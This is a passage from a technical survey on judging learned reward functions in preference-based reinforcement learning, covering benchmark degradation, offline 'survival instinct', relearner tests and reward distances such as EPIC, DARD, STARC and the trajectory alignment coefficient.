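| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87% |
| flow-merge-random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 58% |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5% |
| halfcheetah-expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
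| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

These are averages over three seeds, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Shin and colleagues also report results for three kitchen tasks, but at least one of those percentages must be wrong. They give 16.7% for kitchen-mixed, where the formula should give 0% because the average reward led to a higher return than the true reward.

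Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the agent trained on the true reward gets 100. When the random policy is the worst of the alternatives, the degradation is 100% minus the score of the best trivial reward. In 9 of the 14 datasets other than the kitchen tasks, a trivial reward scores above 90. By the usual threshold, a constant reward would count as near-optimal.

The average-reward control is necessary because a high score does not by itself show that a learned reward is informative. Shin and colleagues report scores of 93.5 on maze2d-umaze and 93.6 on hopper-medium for rewards learned from simulated preferences. The average reward scores 13 on maze2d-umaze, so the reward learned for that task clearly contains useful information. On hopper-medium the average reward scores 104, so the learned reward did slightly worse than a reward with no information.

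Shin and colleagues ran their main tests on datasets with a degradation of about 20% or more. For a larger maze that meets this threshold, they also collected preferences from six people. The best version of their method scored 87 there, with a return of 122.6 compared with 134.6 using the true reward. This result is much better evidence than a higher score on hopper-medium would be.

### Why scores exceed 100

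The highest score that Shin and colleagues report is 176.4, on halfcheetah-expert. On that dataset, 100 stands for the return of 467.8 that the agent trained on the true reward achieved, and 0 for the random policy's −285.8. A score of 176.4 therefore corresponds to a return of

$$-285.8+1.764\times(467.8+285.8)\approx1{,}044$$

On halfcheetah-medium, the same algorithm trained the same robot with the same true reward to a return of 4,096. The two datasets differ only in their recordings, and those in the expert dataset come from a better policy. The reference return of 467.8 is therefore very low. If 4,096 counted as 100, the return of 1,044 would score only 30. The learned reward improved on a failed training run, but its agent was still far from optimal.

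The low reference may result from the expert recordings containing little except fast running. An agent that makes a small mistake soon reaches states where it has no examples of how to recover. On this dataset, even the average reward scores 106.

A score above 100 can also come from a learned reward that is easier to learn from than the true one, as Christiano and colleagues suggested. Rajaram and colleagues report a possible example on kitchen-partial, a task where a robot arm operates kitchen appliances. Their learned reward led to a score of 65 and the true reward to 45, on a fixed scale where an expert scores about 100. Two other learned rewards led to about 60. However, the standard deviation for the true reward was 31 across eight seeds, so chance may explain part of the difference.

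Very small returns can inflate scores, just as weak training can. On kitchen-complete, Shin and colleagues report a score of 158.8 for one learned reward, but the true reward's return is only about 0.3, so the absolute improvement is less than 0.2. A score above 100 is therefore worth checking against the returns used to calculate it.

### How wrong rewards can lead to good behaviour

Imitation explains part of what Shin and colleagues found. Their algorithm gives each recorded action a weight that grows with its estimated advantage. If every reward is zero, all advantages are zero and all weights are equal, so the agent imitates the recordings, which works well when they come from a good policy.

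Copying the data cannot explain why agents trained on wrong rewards sometimes do better than the policy that produced it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms to investigate this. They replaced the true rewards with zero or with random numbers between 0 and 1, or reversed their signs. On several datasets for the hopping robot, agents trained on all three kinds of wrong reward hopped well and stayed upright for longer than agents trained to imitate the data.

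Li, Misra and colleagues attribute this to the pessimism of offline algorithms. An agent that can't try things out can't check whether an unfamiliar action is good, so the algorithm assigns low values to actions that lead away from the recorded states. The agent learns to plan many steps ahead to stay where it has data, which they call a "survival instinct".

A simplified calculation shows how this can outweigh a reversed reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and hopping normally earns 0.5 per step. With the sign reversed, hopping forever is worth

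$$\frac{-0.5}{1-0.99}=-50$$

Because the reward penalises every hop, the agent would do best to fall at once if a fall ended the episode with a value of 0. But the recordings stop when the robot falls, so the algorithm has no data about what happens next. If it assumes the worst possible reward from then on, a fall leads to a value of −100, and hopping becomes the better choice.

This depends on how the experimenter treats the end of an episode, as it did in the delivery world. When Li, Misra and colleagues trained on wrong rewards, they removed the steps that record a fall as a true end of the episode, so the fall looked like a point where the data run out.

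They proved that an offline agent can learn near-optimal behaviour from a wrong reward $\tilde r$ under three main conditions. The dataset must cover the states and actions that an optimal policy would visit. The algorithm must be pessimistic enough and have enough data. Finally, the data must have a "positive bias", which means that

$$J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\pi)\le\varepsilon$$

for every policy $\pi$ that stays within the data and is optimal for $\tilde r$ among the policies that do so. (The full definition also covers policies that come close to this.) The agent's policy regret is then at most about $\varepsilon$, plus an error that shrinks with more pessimism and more data.

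The last condition matters most. If an optimal policy produced all the recordings, a policy can stay within the data only by behaving optimally, so $\varepsilon$ is 0 for every possible reward. The condition can also hold for poor recordings if bad behaviour ends them early. In the hopping data, long episodes have high returns because the robot must stay upright to produce them, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time is fairly good.

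The reward matters again where the condition fails. All HalfCheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs, and in most cases training on them with wrong rewards did at best about as well as imitation. Wrong rewards also did worse than the true reward on hopping and walking data from many different policies, because these data contain both good and bad ways to stay upright. The algorithm matters too, since conservative Q-learning, one of the five, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walking robot.

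The effect may explain an odd result from Rajaram and colleagues. When they flipped 40% of the human labels for a dataset of moderately good and expert walking, one standard method learned a reward whose correlation with the true reward was −0.14. The agent trained on this learned reward still scored 94, compared with 108 for an agent trained on the true reward. With 20% of labels flipped, the correlation was only 0.11 and the score was 109. These scores are poor evidence that the method tolerates wrong labels. Training an agent on zero reward would show how much of the scores came from the recorded walking.

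### Making a benchmark depend on the reward

Li, Misra and colleagues recommend that evaluations of offline algorithms include training on wrong rewards as well as the true one. To summarise the results, they propose an estimate of the positive bias:

$$\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\big(\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\;0\big)}$$

where $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the optimal return and the other terms are the returns from zero, random and reversed rewards. If the optimum is 100 and the worst of these agents earns 80, the estimate is 5. If even the worst one matches the optimum, the estimate is infinite, as it was for the expert datasets of the hopping and walking robots.

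The estimated bias uses the worst of the wrong rewards, while the degradation formula uses the best trivial one, so they can give conflicting results. Suppose a policy trained with the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0, while training with zero or average rewards gives 95, random rewards 90 and reversed rewards 20. The estimated bias is only 1.25, which suggests the dataset is sensitive to the reward, but the degradation is 5%, which suggests it is useless for testing rewards. The degradation is the better guide for tests of preference learning, because a method that learned nothing would look successful on this dataset. Methods are also much more likely to learn an uninformative reward than an exactly reversed one.

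An experimenter can also choose data that make the reward necessary for learning good behaviour. Recordings of random behaviour, or of many different tasks, contain similar amounts of good and bad behaviour, and fixed-length episodes keep recordings from ending early when the robot fails. These choices make the data less biased but also make learning harder.

One way to test whether the learned reward affects behaviour is to teach opposite behaviours from the same recordings. Shin and colleagues recorded random movements of a cart with a pole attached, in episodes of 200 steps, and used preferences to teach one agent to spin the pole clockwise and another to spin it counter-clockwise. The recordings contain about 72 steps of spinning in each direction per episode. The trained agents spun the pole in the desired direction for 128 and 190 steps, respectively. A constant reward could not have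 produced both results, because it would have given both agents the same training data.

### Training a new agent on the finished reward

Offline experiments fit the reward first and then train an agent on it. Christiano and colleagues, and most work on robot control since, instead train the reward and the agent together. The agent trains on the current reward, people or a formula compare segments of its latest behaviour, and the experimenter uses the comparisons to update the reward before the agent trains again. The published score is this agent's score, so it shows that the whole procedure works, but not that another agent could learn the task from the final reward.

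McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested the final learned reward separately. They call the original agent the sampler because it supplies the segments for comparison. After training the sampler, they discarded it, froze the learned reward and used that reward to train a new agent, the relearner, from random initial weights. They used the same training algorithm and settings as for the sampler, and scored the relearner by the true reward.

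Their main experiment used HalfCheetah with 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step segments, collected in 50 rounds. They varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each.

Longer training improved the samplers' performance but worsened the relearners'. An experimenter who looked only at the sampler would therefore have chosen the longest training, which produced the least useful reward.

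McKinney and colleagues suspect that the cause is the set of segments used to train the reward model. With 1 million steps, the sampler trains for 20,000 steps between rounds of comparisons, and it is still running badly in many of those rounds. With 8 million steps, it trains for 160,000 steps between rounds and is soon good at the task. Most comparisons are then between two segments of fast running, and few cover the change from poor behaviour to good. A new agent starts out behaving poorly, and the reward model may guide it badly because it was trained on few examples of such behaviour.

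The sampler never had to use the final reward in this way. It had learned the basics from earlier versions of the reward, so by the time the final version arrived, it already ran well and had only to learn which kinds of fast running were better. The reward was also corrected during training, since new comparisons would show any odd behaviour that an error in the reward encouraged. Christiano and colleagues had found that collecting feedback during training stopped their agent from exploiting such errors. A relearner gets no corrections, so it can exploit whatever errors remain.

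The HalfCheetah result doesn't show whether the rewards themselves are at fault, because the best policy under a frozen reward might be good but too hard for a new agent to find. McKinney and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment, on a grid small enough for exact planning. The grid has two rooms with a narrow gap between them, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. Because the planning is exact apart from a little deliberate randomness, the fault must be in the reward itself.

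The samplers had mostly stayed in the inner room, so the reward model had little data about the outer one. Neural networks can give almost any output for inputs unlike their training data, and the model assigned some cells in the outer room a higher reward than any cell in the inner room. A planner that considers the whole grid plans a direct route to such a cell, although nothing had led the samplers there.

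Averaging five separately trained reward networks solved the problem on this grid, with every relearner doing at least as well as its sampler. If the networks' errors are independent, averaging reduces the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt5\approx2.2$, which makes an unvisited cell less likely to look better than the inner room. The samplers' own results hardly changed, so evaluating them alone would have shown almost no benefit from averaging.

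Longer training of the sampler did not harm the relearners on a simpler grid with a single goal. HalfCheetah's true reward is also very simple, so McKinney and colleagues don't claim that shorter training or averaging would help in larger tasks.

A relearning failure matters to experimenters who plan to reuse the learned reward, for example with a better training algorithm or a different robot, so they need the relearner's score. Someone who only needs one robot to work in the environment where it trained can keep the sampler and discard the reward. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that yields only a good sampler has learned a policy from preferences rather than a reward function.

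The delivery-world experiments include a test of this kind, because value iteration plans from scratch on a finished reward and covers every cell of the map. Offline training also starts from scratch, but its pessimism keeps the agent away from unfamiliar states, where a learned reward is most likely to be wrong. A reward can therefore do well in an offline benchmark and still fail when a new agent is free to explore.

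## Judging a learned reward without training a policy

All the scores so far require a policy, and training one takes a lot of compute outside small grids. A low score may also reflect poor training instead of a bad reward. Gleave and colleagues point out that an incorrect reward can also get a perfect score. Suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A. If A is later closed off, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the person's last choice.

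Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the reward function itself. The cheapest uses nothing but more preference labels.

### Accuracy on held-out preferences

The experimenter sets aside some labelled pairs before fitting, then counts how often the learned reward gives the higher partial return to the segment the person preferred. This takes seconds and needs neither the true reward nor a simulator. But a reward that is too high by a constant on every move can score perfectly and still make the van drive forever. High accuracy can also mislead in tasks where the constant does no harm.

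In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this on three simulated robot-arm tasks. The arm has to touch a target in Reacher, bring a spoon of food to a person's mouth in Feeding, and scratch a spot on a person's arm in Itch Scratching. They recorded an expert policy with different amounts of noise added, labelled pairs of recordings using the true reward, and fitted each learned reward to 52,326 pairs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three seeds each.

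| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | True return: learned / true reward | Success rate: learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

To check whether poor training had caused the failures, Tien and colleagues also scored both policies by the learned reward. In Reacher, the bad policy scored 45.0 and the good one 3.4. The bad policy also scored higher in the other two tasks, so poor training does not explain the failures.

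In Feeding, the learned reward favoured a small *signed* difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, rather than a small absolute difference. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, where the two are equal. Behind the head, the signed difference is negative, so the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth.

A simplified calculation shows how little this error lowers accuracy. Let $x$ be the distance of the spoon in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward is $-|x|$ and the learned one is $-x$. Suppose 95% of test positions are in front, and distances from the mouth have the same distribution on both sides. Both positions are in front in 90.25% of pairs, and the learned reward ranks all of these correctly. In another 9.5%, one position is in front and one behind, and it ranks half of these correctly. Both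 are behind in the remaining 0.25%, and it ranks all of these incorrectly. Its accuracy is therefore $90.25\%+4.75\%=95\%$, but the learned reward is highest when the spoon is as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

In Reacher, the learned reward failed because its inputs included irrelevant information. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the size of the action, but the learned reward also received the joint angles and speeds, some of which happened to correlate with good behaviour in the recordings. The arm trained on this reward folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward had correctly rated a recording with a folded arm below one that reached the target, but no recording showed a folded arm spinning at that speed. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved greatly.

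Causal confusion is mistaking a feature that accompanies good behaviour for one that makes it good. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens while fitting a reward. An agent can make a similar mistake even with the correct reward. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent may learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

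Accuracy at predicting preferences is useful for rejecting rewards. A reward that can't predict preferences on familiar behaviour is unlikely to work elsewhere, unless the labels are very noisy. But accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between the rewards that remain. Tien and colleagues found that validation accuracy did not correlate strongly with policy performance, that raising it sometimes made the policy worse, and that even rewards with over 99% test accuracy sometimes failed.

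### When two reward functions are the same

An experimenter who knows the true reward can compare the learned reward with it directly. Skalse and colleagues explain why averaging the difference between the two rewards' values doesn't work. Doubling every reward may produce a large difference but leaves the best policy unchanged. If all rewards are tiny, reversing every sign produces a tiny difference but makes the best policy the worst.

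A sensible reward distance should therefore be zero for reward functions that are equivalent. Besides multiplication by a positive number $\lambda$, the main change that preserves the optimal policies is potential shaping. The experimenter assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays the agent for moving to a state of higher potential:

$$r'(s,a,s')=\lambda\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

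Over an endless episode with discounting, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. That amount depends on the start state, which the agent doesn't choose. Knox and colleagues showed that the optimal advantage can serve as a reward. It comes from the same operation with $\Phi=V^*_r$, followed by averaging over the possible next states.

### EPIC: compare rewards after removing shaping

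Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping by converting each reward function to a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the experimenter chooses. The second and third terms estimate the average reward for leaving $s'$ and for leaving $s$, which cancels the potentials of both states. The last term removes any constant.

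The next step is to calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward has no effect. The distance is

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

A task with two cells, left (L) and right (R), is small enough to work through by hand. At every step the van either stays in its cell or switches to the other, and $\gamma=0.5$. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in R and 0 otherwise. The first learned reward adds shaping to the true reward, with $\Phi(L)=0$ and $\Phi(R)=4$. The second is 1 for moving from L to R, but 0 for staying in R. All averages are uniform.

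| Move | True reward | Shaped reward | Arrival reward | Standard form of true and shaped | Standard form of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L → L | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| L → R | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| R → L | 0 | −4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.125 |
| R → R | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

For the arrival reward, the average reward is 0.5 for leaving L, 0 for leaving R, and 0.25 overall. The entry for R → R is therefore $0+0.5\times0-0-0.5\times0.25=-0.125$.

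The shaped reward looks very different from the true one, but both have the same standard form, so their distance is 0. The arrival reward has a correlation of 0.447 with the true reward, which gives a distance of $\sqrt{(1-0.447)/2}\approx0.53$. A van that maximises the arrival reward shuttles between the two cells, and its true return, averaged over both start cells, is 1. Random driving also earns 1 and the optimum is 2, so the van's normalised return is 0.

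EPIC assumes that episodes never end. Under that assumption, and with discounting, adding a constant to every reward is a form of shaping that doesn't change which policy is optimal. In the delivery world, where episodes end, it can change the optimal policy. To apply EPIC there, an experimenter has to represent the end of an episode as a state with a reward of 0 that the van never leaves, and include that state in the coverage distribution. Otherwise, a reward that is 2 too high on every move before the episode ends has a distance of 0 from the true reward.

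Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a ball must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned one reward by regression on the true reward values, one from preferences, and two from expert demonstrations. They also built a fifth, called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited spot, where it is higher than at the goal. To measure returns, they trained agents from scratch with nine seeds, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

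| Reward | EPIC, random coverage | EPIC, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

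For the four learned rewards, small EPIC distances go with good returns and large distances with bad, even in the changed maze. A policy trained in the original maze would run into the moved wall, so its score would not have shown that the reward was still good. But the four rewards fall into two groups, so they can only show that EPIC separates good rewards from bad ones. Within the good group, the reward with the larger distance did better in the changed maze.

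Mirage shows how much the result depends on the coverage distribution. Random movement hardly ever reaches the faulty spot and an expert never goes there, so coverage from either one makes Mirage look better than any of the learned rewards. Coverage that mixes random and expert behaviour reveals the fault. The same gap in coverage made held-out accuracy misleading for Tien and colleagues, and it would also hide the rewards that McKinney and colleagues found in unvisited cells.

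### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on policy regret, for tasks with finitely many states and actions:

$$J_r(\pi^*_r)-J_r(\pi^*_{\hat r})\le\frac{16K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(r,\hat r)$$

Here $\lVert r\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward, and $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution matches the two optimal policies. If either policy makes some move four times as often as that move occurs in the coverage distribution, $K$ must be at least 4. If either policy makes a move that never occurs in the coverage distribution, no finite $K$ works and the guarantee does not hold.

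The limit is very loose. In the two-cell task, an optimal van stays in R forever, and that move makes up a quarter of the coverage, so $K=4$. If $\lVert r\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of the rewards, it equals 0.71, and the limit for the arrival reward is

$$\frac{16\times4\times0.71}{0.5}\times0.53\approx48$$

The actual regret is 1, and no policy in this task can have a regret above 2. The theorem would rule out the worst possible behaviour only for distances below about 0.02. The theorem's value is mostly theoretical, in that it guarantees that regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, whatever the transitions are, as long as coverage is adequate.

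### DARD: avoid impossible moves

EPIC standardises a reward using randomly paired states, including pairs that no single move connects. For a household robot, this could mean computing the learned reward for a jump from the kitchen to the bedroom. Gleave and colleagues consider this an advantage because a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But a network can output almost any number for a type of move that was absent from its training data.

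For example, suppose the van is in a row of three cells. It can stay or move one cell, $\gamma$ is 0.5, and every step that ends in the third cell earns 1. The learned reward is right for all seven possible moves, but it gives 10 instead of 1 for a jump from the first cell to the third, which the van can't make. The EPIC distance is 0.51 when the standard form uses uniform averages and the comparison covers only the seven possible moves. That is nearly as large as the distance for the arrival reward in the two-cell task, even though this learned reward leads to perfect behaviour.

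Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to avoid this. Its standard form looks like EPIC's:

$$C_T(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r(s',A,S'')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S',A,S'')\big]$$

$S'$ is now a state that the agent can reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one that it can reach from $s'$. The experimenter needs a transition model to generate these states. The last term can still combine two states that are not one move apart, but they are close together. The correlation step is the same as in EPIC.

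Wulfe and colleagues compared the measures on Reacher and on Bouncing Balls, a task where an agent must reach a goal without hitting moving balls. The table shows results for the two rewards they learned by realistic methods, with coverage from random behaviour and five repetitions.

| Task and reward | EPIC | DARD | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, true reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
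| Reacher, preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |
| Bouncing Balls, true reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.6 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC ranked the two learned rewards in the wrong order. The one with the smaller distance led to a return of 33, and the other led to 82. In Bouncing Balls, EPIC ranked them correctly. Agents trained on the learned rewards did better there than the agent trained on the true reward, probably because Wulfe and colleagues had fitted the regression to a shaped reward that is easier to learn from. Yet EPIC's distances of about 0.7 suggest that both learned rewards are unrelated to the true one.

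To check their explanation, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model on randomly paired states, like those EPIC uses. Its EPIC distance was only 0.014 in Bouncing Balls and 0.027 in Reacher, so impossible moves do seem to be the cause. The size of the effect may be unusual, however, because they designed the Bouncing Balls network's input features to make such moves troublesome.

DARD ranked the rewards correctly in both tasks, even when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the real transitions with learned ones. But its values are hard to interpret, and no single distance can serve as the threshold for a good reward. In Reacher, an excellent reward has a distance of 0.050, while one that loses 60% of the return has a distance of 0.064. With coverage from expert behaviour, the excellent reward has a distance of 0.184.

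DARD also has trouble when all the moves available in a state have nearly equal rewards, such as when a robot takes very small steps and its reward is the distance to a goal. Small errors in the learned reward then outweigh the real differences between moves. Wulfe and colleagues found this in the maze that Gleave and colleagues had used to test EPIC, so EPIC and DARD have each done well in their inventors' experiments and poorly in at least one of the other group's tasks.

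### STARC: limits in both directions

Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Like EPIC and DARD, they remove shaping, but they also remove differences in how a reward is spread over chance outcomes. In the gamble from the first section, which pays 9 or loses 10 with equal probability, replacing both outcomes with −0.5 changes no policy's average return. The standard form should therefore be the same before and after. One that meets this requirement is

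$$c(r)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[r(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}_r(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}_r(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $\pi$ is any fixed policy, such as the random one. Skalse and colleagues call it value-adjusted levelling, or VAL. To get the distance, the experimenter divides each standardised reward by its size and measures how far apart the results are:

$$d(r,\hat r)=\left\lVert\frac{c(r)}{\lVert c(r)\rVert}-\frac{c(\hat r)}{\lVert c(\hat r)\rVert}\right\rVert$$

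A standardised reward of zero means that all policies are equally good, and it stays zero. With Euclidean length, the distance between two non-zero rewards ranges from 0 to 2.

In the two-cell task, VAL with a random policy gives the same standard forms as EPIC, because every cell is one move from every other. The arrival reward's distance is 1.05, twice its EPIC distance, only because the scale is twice as long. In the three-cell task, VAL ignores the impossible jump, so the distance is 0 instead of 0.51.

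Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances limit regret from above and below. Take any two policies such that the learned reward rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then for some constant $U$ that depends on the environment and the chosen norms,

$$J_r(\pi_1)-J_r(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-\min_\pi J_r(\pi)\big)\,d(r,\hat r)$$

This covers every way of improving a policy by the learned reward, including incomplete training. The lower limit has the same form with a smaller constant $L$, and at least one such pair of policies loses that much or more. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

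Requiring a good worst case is stricter than requiring near-optimal behaviour, though. A learned reward that ranks three places A, C, B instead of A, B, C has a positive STARC distance from the correct reward, because some change from B to C would raise the learned reward while lowering the correct one. But an agent that can reach A and plans perfectly will still go there, so the error doesn't affect its behaviour.

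### Why one side proves a limit and the other denies it

Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC gives an upper bound on worst-case regret, while Skalse and colleagues state that it gives none. Both results are correct because they concern different kinds of bound. Gleave and colleagues bound regret relative to the size of the rewards, $\lVert r\rVert_2$. Skalse and colleagues require a bound relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve, which can be tiny even when the rewards are huge.

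Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, and a coin toss then adds 1,000 to its reward or subtracts 1,000, whichever button it pressed. The true reward also includes 1 for pressing the first button, while the learned reward includes 1 for pressing the second. The coin toss causes nearly all the variation in both rewards, so their correlation is almost perfect and the EPIC distance is about 0.0005. But an agent trained on the learned reward always presses the second button, so it never gets the 1 that the true reward gives for pressing the first.

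With a discount factor of 0.5, the regret is 2, which is within the upper bound of 32 from Gleave and colleagues' theorem. That bound is too loose to show that 2 is the largest possible loss. VAL averages out the coin toss, which leaves two exactly opposite rewards at the maximum distance of 2.

Skalse and colleagues' definition is more useful for judging near-optimal behaviour, because the normalised return also compares a loss with what policies can achieve. However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment. Gleave and colleagues noted that no distance can give a lower limit on regret for every environment, because in some, actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by using the transitions of a particular task.

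The theorem also doesn't give a value for the constant $U$, so the experimenter has to find one. Without it, a distance of 0.1 doesn't guarantee any particular normalised return, such as 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues tested how well the distances track regret on randomly generated tasks with 32 states and four actions, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the VAL distance. Replacing Euclidean length with the sum of absolute values raised VAL's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm can have a much larger effect than this. With one unsuitable combination of norms, the correlation for EPIC's standard form fell to 0.052.

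VAL did better than EPIC's standard form in 40 of 42 combinations of norms, so its advantage doesn't depend on a single favourable choice of norms. But the rewards were random numbers, not learned from preferences, so the experiment did not cover the errors on unfamiliar moves that caused problems in Wulfe and colleagues' experiments.

Large tasks add a further problem, because the experimenter has to estimate the distance from samples. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and four others in Reacher. They got 0.90 for a shaped version of the true reward, 1.26 for a version with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but they are too inaccurate to use in the theorem, since the distance should have been 0 for the shaped version and 2 for the reversed one.

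### The trajectory alignment coefficient

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare the learned reward with the true one, which is unavailable in most real applications. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an experimenter without the true reward could compare several learned rewards with each other, since a result that different methods agree on is more likely to be correct. Causal confusion weakens this argument, because every model fitted to the feeding data could agree by learning the same signed difference.

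Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, went back to human preferences. Their trajectory alignment coefficient compares a person's ranking of whole trajectories, or of mixtures of trajectories, with the ranking by discounted return under the reward being tested:

$$\sigma=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

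In their example, a safe drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option, a drive that ends safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, returns 4 on average. The reward ranks this risky drive above staying parked, but a person would presumably rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

When there are no ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus 1. In the example, an accuracy of 5/6 gives the same 0.67. Unlike the usual accuracy test, it compares whole trajectories, which show how an episode ends and, if they differ in length, also reveal a wrong constant in the reward. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping never changes the coefficient as long as the two options in each pair have the same distribution of start states. Gleave and colleagues had shown why this condition matters when they correlated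 the returns of whole episodes with random starts and got a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. They repeatedly chose between two reward functions for a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better than agents trained on the other. Participants who saw only the reward functions chose correctly 65% of the time, and those who also saw the coefficient did so 93% of the time.

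This suggests that the coefficient ranked the better reward higher in nearly all the pairs used. However, the "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, not from a person. The result therefore shows how well the coefficient works with consistent preferences on one small task.

It is less clear how many comparisons the coefficient needs. In the same grid world, coefficients from ranking 12 trajectories (66 pairs) correlated highly with those from 1,200 trajectories. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to filter candidate rewards for a racing game, but it did not predict which trained agents people would prefer until the dataset was large enough. The main experiments had collected 10 preferences per round for at most four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little to their results. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*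 (2026) uses the same formula to learn rewards and to tune them by hand.

A larger dataset doesn't help if all the trajectories come from the same kind of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking trajectories that differ clearly, such as those from agents partly trained on different rewards. By the same logic, the most informative trajectory to add is one from an agent fully trained on the learned reward. In Reacher, a single comparison between the spinning arm and one that touches the target would have shown that the learned reward was wrong, but producing the spinning trajectory requires training a policy on that reward.

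### When a measure can replace a policy score

| Measure | Needs the true reward | Needs the task's transitions | Other requirement | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | no | no | labelled pairs | pairs omit what the trained agent does |
| EPIC | yes | no | coverage distribution | unreliable values for impossible moves |
| DARD | yes | yes, or a learned model | coverage distribution | neighbouring moves have similar rewards |
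| STARC with VAL | yes | samples are enough | values of a fixed policy | large estimation errors in big tasks |
| Trajectory alignment coefficient | no | no | rankings of varied trajectories | too few or too similar trajectories |
| Normalised return | yes | yes, or a simulator | a trained or planned policy | holds for one task and one algorithm |

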